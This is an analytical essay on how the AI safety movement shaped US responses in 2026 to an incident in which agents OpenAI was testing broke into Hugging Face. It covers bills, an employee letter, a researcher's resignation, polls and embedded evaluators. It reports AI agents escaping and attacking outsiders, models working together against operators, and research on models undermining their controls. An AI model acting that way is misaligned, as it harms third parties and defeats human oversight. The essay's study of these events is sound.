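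The other results are conversations. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch hopes to work with Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, on rules for models that companies use only internally. Such rules would close the loophole Leicht worried about. The idea is useful, and the group got to discuss it by holding a conference. *AMA PauseAI US needs money* reports that the American group lobbies Congress, works with SAG-AFTRA and got supporters to call California legislators about SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed.

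The September march in San Francisco ended at City Hall, where protesters urged the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency. A city can't stop anyone from training a model, but a few hundred organised residents might influence its government, and the government's response would be easy to trace.

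## The response to the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. By December, Congress had three detailed bills on advanced AI, outside researchers were working inside Anthropic, and the heads of six technology companies had signed a safety accord with a president who opposes most AI regulation. Movement-builders had long argued that a movement can use a crisis only if it exists beforehand. The break-in is a fairly good test of that argument, because the movement had trained or funded some of the people who responded and had no connection to others.

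### The argument had already started

In April, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Decoder reports that Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency that could block dangerous models.

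So the main proposals of the autumn were older than the break-in. The accident could make them urgent, but it didn't produce them.

### The first week

OpenAI's part in the break-in became public on 21 July. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House, citing the break-in. Trahan and Obernolte introduced their FRONTIER Act the same day. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes it as a federal version of the California and New York laws, with an added power to shut models down in an emergency. The act would also have permanently overridden state rules.

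A bill like FRONTIER takes more than two days to write. Its sponsors had presented a long draft on the same subject in June, and they borrowed from state laws that the safety network had done a good deal to shape. The break-in probably determined the bill's timing, but the text came from years of earlier work. Lieu's bill is harder to attribute to anyone other than Lieu.

Other responses needed no movement. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported that within a week Nvidia had formed a coalition with Adobe, CrowdStrike and others to build security tools. California's attorney general later served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Security firms and prosecutors react this way to any serious computer crime. Without a safety network, the response might have consisted mostly of subpoenas and new security products, which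 would have done little to change how fast companies build AI.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow development later, and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement did not mention the break-in. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

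People who disagreed with one another signed because the request was modest. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed anyway because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

The signatures were also unevenly spread across companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. It found that 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees (9.8%) had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. Nearly half the names came from Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the movement. The letter is better evidence of worry among senior researchers at rival companies than of worry among most of those companies' staff.

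Two non-profits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise the letter. They probably made a real difference, because employees of competing companies can't easily recruit one another, and few people want to be the first to sign. Collecting more than 1,100 names within a week of OpenAI's disclosure would have been very fast, so the organisers may well have started earlier. In that case, the break-in drew attention to a letter they would have published anyway.

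Earlier employee campaigns asked for more. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven in 2018 wanted the company to give up a contract, and it did. Belfield thought AI workers succeeded in such campaigns because they shared a culture and were hard to replace. The signatories of 2026 were more senior, but they addressed the government, threatened nothing and asked for something their own chief executives could endorse, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Employees may not keep their bargaining power for long. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, warned AI company staff that their voice matters only until AI can do their jobs.

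Two later efforts look more like the Maven campaign. According to Astral Codex Ten, after the chief executives promised in September to control the pace of AI, the organiser Pamela Mishkin started the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to hold them to it, and Cassie Pritchard tried to form a safety-focused union. Either group could eventually threaten a company with the loss of its workers, which the letter did not do.

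### The investigators and the pauses

On 26 August METR and Redwood Research published the first independent investigation of the break-in, a 91-page report. An ordinary security company could have traced how the agents got out, but far fewer people had spent years studying why AI agents might work together against their operators' wishes. The movement had trained or paid many of these people.

People from the same small group advised Congress. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn, three of the five witnesses were METR's president Chris Painter, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes forecasts of AI development. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who was impressed by how much the senators already knew and who heard one ask whether they should simply make recursive self-improvement illegal. The observer clearly wanted the hearing to go well,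 but the witness list independently supports the claim about preparation.

Rodriguez's appeal for recruits shows how hard it is to assemble such people afterwards. Late in 2026 she urged listeners to apply for several AI safety jobs before Christmas. She cited Claire Zabel of Coefficient, who notes that if changing careers takes three months, a year leaves only nine months of useful work. Waiting another month would lose more than a tenth of that. Coefficient was also offering founders up to $20 million to build new organisations. These recruits and organisations would have come too late to investigate the break-in in August.

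The training pauses of that summer depended much less on the movement. Mowshowitz wrote that by the end of July, Altman had said on a podcast that OpenAI had at least partly stopped to deal with its problems. Anthropic found break-ins by its own models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Any company whose software has just attacked outsiders has legal and commercial reasons to stop. The accident also frightened people inside the industry. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that at a conference that autumn, the head of one AI laboratory said the accident had made them substantially more worried about losing control.

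### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

The public took longer to react. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled that in mid-August people had started to hear about the break-in, but it "wasn't huge yet". People were much angrier about data centres. On 4 September, in a letter hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the laboratories to agree immediately on how to pace their work.

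Four days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic after about four months. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 170 million views. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. According to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile carried by Hindustan Times, he had read *Superintelligence* at school and mixed with rationalists in London after university. A friend once tried and failed to persuade him to leave pretraining, arguing that it was dangerous for the world.

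This is a success for movement-building, but a very indirect one. The movement's ideas reached Coxon about ten years before he resigned, and in the meantime he helped two companies build more capable models.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the government and the laboratories to jointly limit the speed of AI development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it within hours. Amodei had made related proposals in June and signed the employees' letter in July, so Coxon probably did not change his mind, but may have made it easier for all four men to speak at once. Seven weeks had passed since OpenAI's disclosure without such an agreement, which suggests that the accident was not enough to produce one. But the letter and the METR report also came out during those weeks, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

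### Whether effective altruists coordinated it

In October The Stanford Review claimed that effective altruists had run a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. It said they had used the break-in, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence.

Many of the personal and financial ties the Review lists are real. Encode, which helped with the letter, receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, used to be a director at Longview Philanthropy. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an effective altruism society at Exeter in 2015. Ajeya Cotra, an author of the METR and Redwood report, used to work at Coefficient and is married to Christiano. The Review also counts accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum and a past romance, which are even weaker evidence.

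These ties prove that several parts of the response involved people from one small network, but not that anyone planned the parts together. Proving that would take evidence such as a message between the letter's organisers and Coxon, and the Review offers none. It also describes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down, but the signatories asked only for the means to do so. Anthropic's donations to Lieu and Obernolte, which the Review mentions too, would be better evidence if neither man had already shown an interest in AI, but Obernolte had been drafting a bill for months.

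The evidence about Coxon's publicity is stronger. His account on X was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Kokotajlo and Encode's general counsel shared his post within 15 minutes. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the technology publication Pirate Wires saw an email in which a communications firm called DEY. tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September, and two people told Pirate Wires that the firm was working with him. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reports that DEY. represents Yudkowsky and had arranged interviews for Soares at the same time. The firm's other clients have included Gebru, one of effective altruism's harshest critics.

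On the day of that email, a Fox News presenter asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward. "Not at all," he replied. RedState, a conservative site hostile to him, fairly points out that his answer is hard to reconcile with the email. Coxon told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote his announcement before he posted it, but had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. He told the Wall Street Journal that he decided to leave on his own and then asked people in AI safety for advice. Neither he nor DEY. replied to Pirate Wires.

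Critics also make a much weaker allegation, that the Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post. L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?* traces this claim to an acquaintance of David Sacks, and notes that nobody can check it now because the newspaper has updated the article. If true, it would mean Coxon briefed a reporter in advance, which is normal before a major announcement.

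The Review quotes no reply from anyone it names. Leaders of effective altruism have answered the general accusation elsewhere. In an AFP article carried by Khaleej Times, one said that the movement has no leader or spokesperson. That is true, but ten people can coordinate in a group chat without a leader. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* offers a better defence, arguing that the AI industry would be far more popular if a paid campaign could get 100 million views in a day. A group allied with the industry had offered influencers $5,000 per video to warn about Chinese AI, with no comparable result.

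Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calls the affair media manipulation by an organised group, but still thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt. The most likely explanation is that Coxon was frightened, made his own decision, got help from people experienced in publicity and then denied having it. The help itself is hardly scandalous, since field-builders have always said they want people ready for such a moment. Denying it was a mistake, because it made ordinary preparation look like something to hide.

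### Comparing the polls

Before the break-in, public concern seemed to be falling. The Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about losing control of AI had dropped by almost half in two years. The movement had been growing quickly, so its warnings evidently weren't enough to keep the public worried. American polls from autumn 2026 had very different results, but their questions covered other topics.

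| Poll | Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, five countries | 2025 | concern about losing control of AI | 36%, down from 67% |
| AP-NORC, US | September 2026 | AI has been developing "too fast" | 64% agree |
| Politico, US | September 2026 | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% agree |
| Shor, US voters | September 2026 | AI is very or somewhat likely to be a possible threat to humanity's survival | 64% agree |
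| Shor, US voters | September 2026 | importance of AI compared with other issues | 22nd of 39 |
| NBC exit poll, US | November 2026 | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in the vote | 56% |

The AP-NORC figure comes from AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and the Politico figure from Forlini. The table's 36% and 64% can't show how much the break-in raised concern, because the first measures worry in five countries and the second measures what American voters think is likely. Shor's summary of the second result is also easy to agree with, since he reported how many voters thought it likely that AI "could pose" a threat, which a person can believe without being worried.

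The first four rows measure concern or agreement, and the last two are closer to measuring salience. Shor recorded a sudden rise in the importance of AI to voters around the time of Coxon's resignation, about two months after the break-in, but voters still ranked 21 issues higher. In the exit poll, more people named corruption, the cost of living, the war in Iran and immigration enforcement than AI and data centres, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*.

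The polls count against the strongest version of the claim about preparation. In July there was no large movement of voters worried about extinction, yet the public reacted anyway. Sun thinks the safety advocates' warnings came when anger about data centres was already growing for other reasons. She also recalls that many of the more technocratic advocates had hesitated to work with Sanders or the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson because they weren't sure a mass movement would help.

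### What the companies had done by December

In his essay, Amodei proposed as a first step embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside an AI company with roughly the same access as its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release. The network therefore supplied both the idea and the people to carry it out, its clearest contribution to the response.

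Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and nearly the same access as its own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It gave up its right to block what they publish, but can still ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

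METR also published the results of a separate long investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work was probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to say this. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk, so outsiders can't fully check those conclusions.

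OpenAI has done less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" and a right to explain publicly what limits the team worked under. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that they did not get the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

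### The accord and the new bills

Trump signed that accord in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP. Evaluators and Amodei had promoted outside checks for months, and public alarm gave Trump a reason to act. The accord's voluntary form reflects his preference for letting the industry regulate itself.

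The Super Intelligence Force, a White House body, held its first meeting in October. It asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a way for companies to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Michael had called the ideology of effective altruism "dangerous" weeks earlier. The administration evidently took up measures that safety advocates support despite disliking their movement. The force later gave the companies until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

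Congress had three serious AI bills before it by 4 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, which makes it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. But most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, and only one Republican backs it.

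Unlike the July version of FRONTIER, all three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Safety groups that had refused to trade away state laws can claim some credit for that, although the Democrats' election victory probably mattered more.

Congress had passed none of them by early December, and Trump can veto any that it does pass. Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat supported a strict AI law, it would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to survive a veto. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting, to have a better chance.
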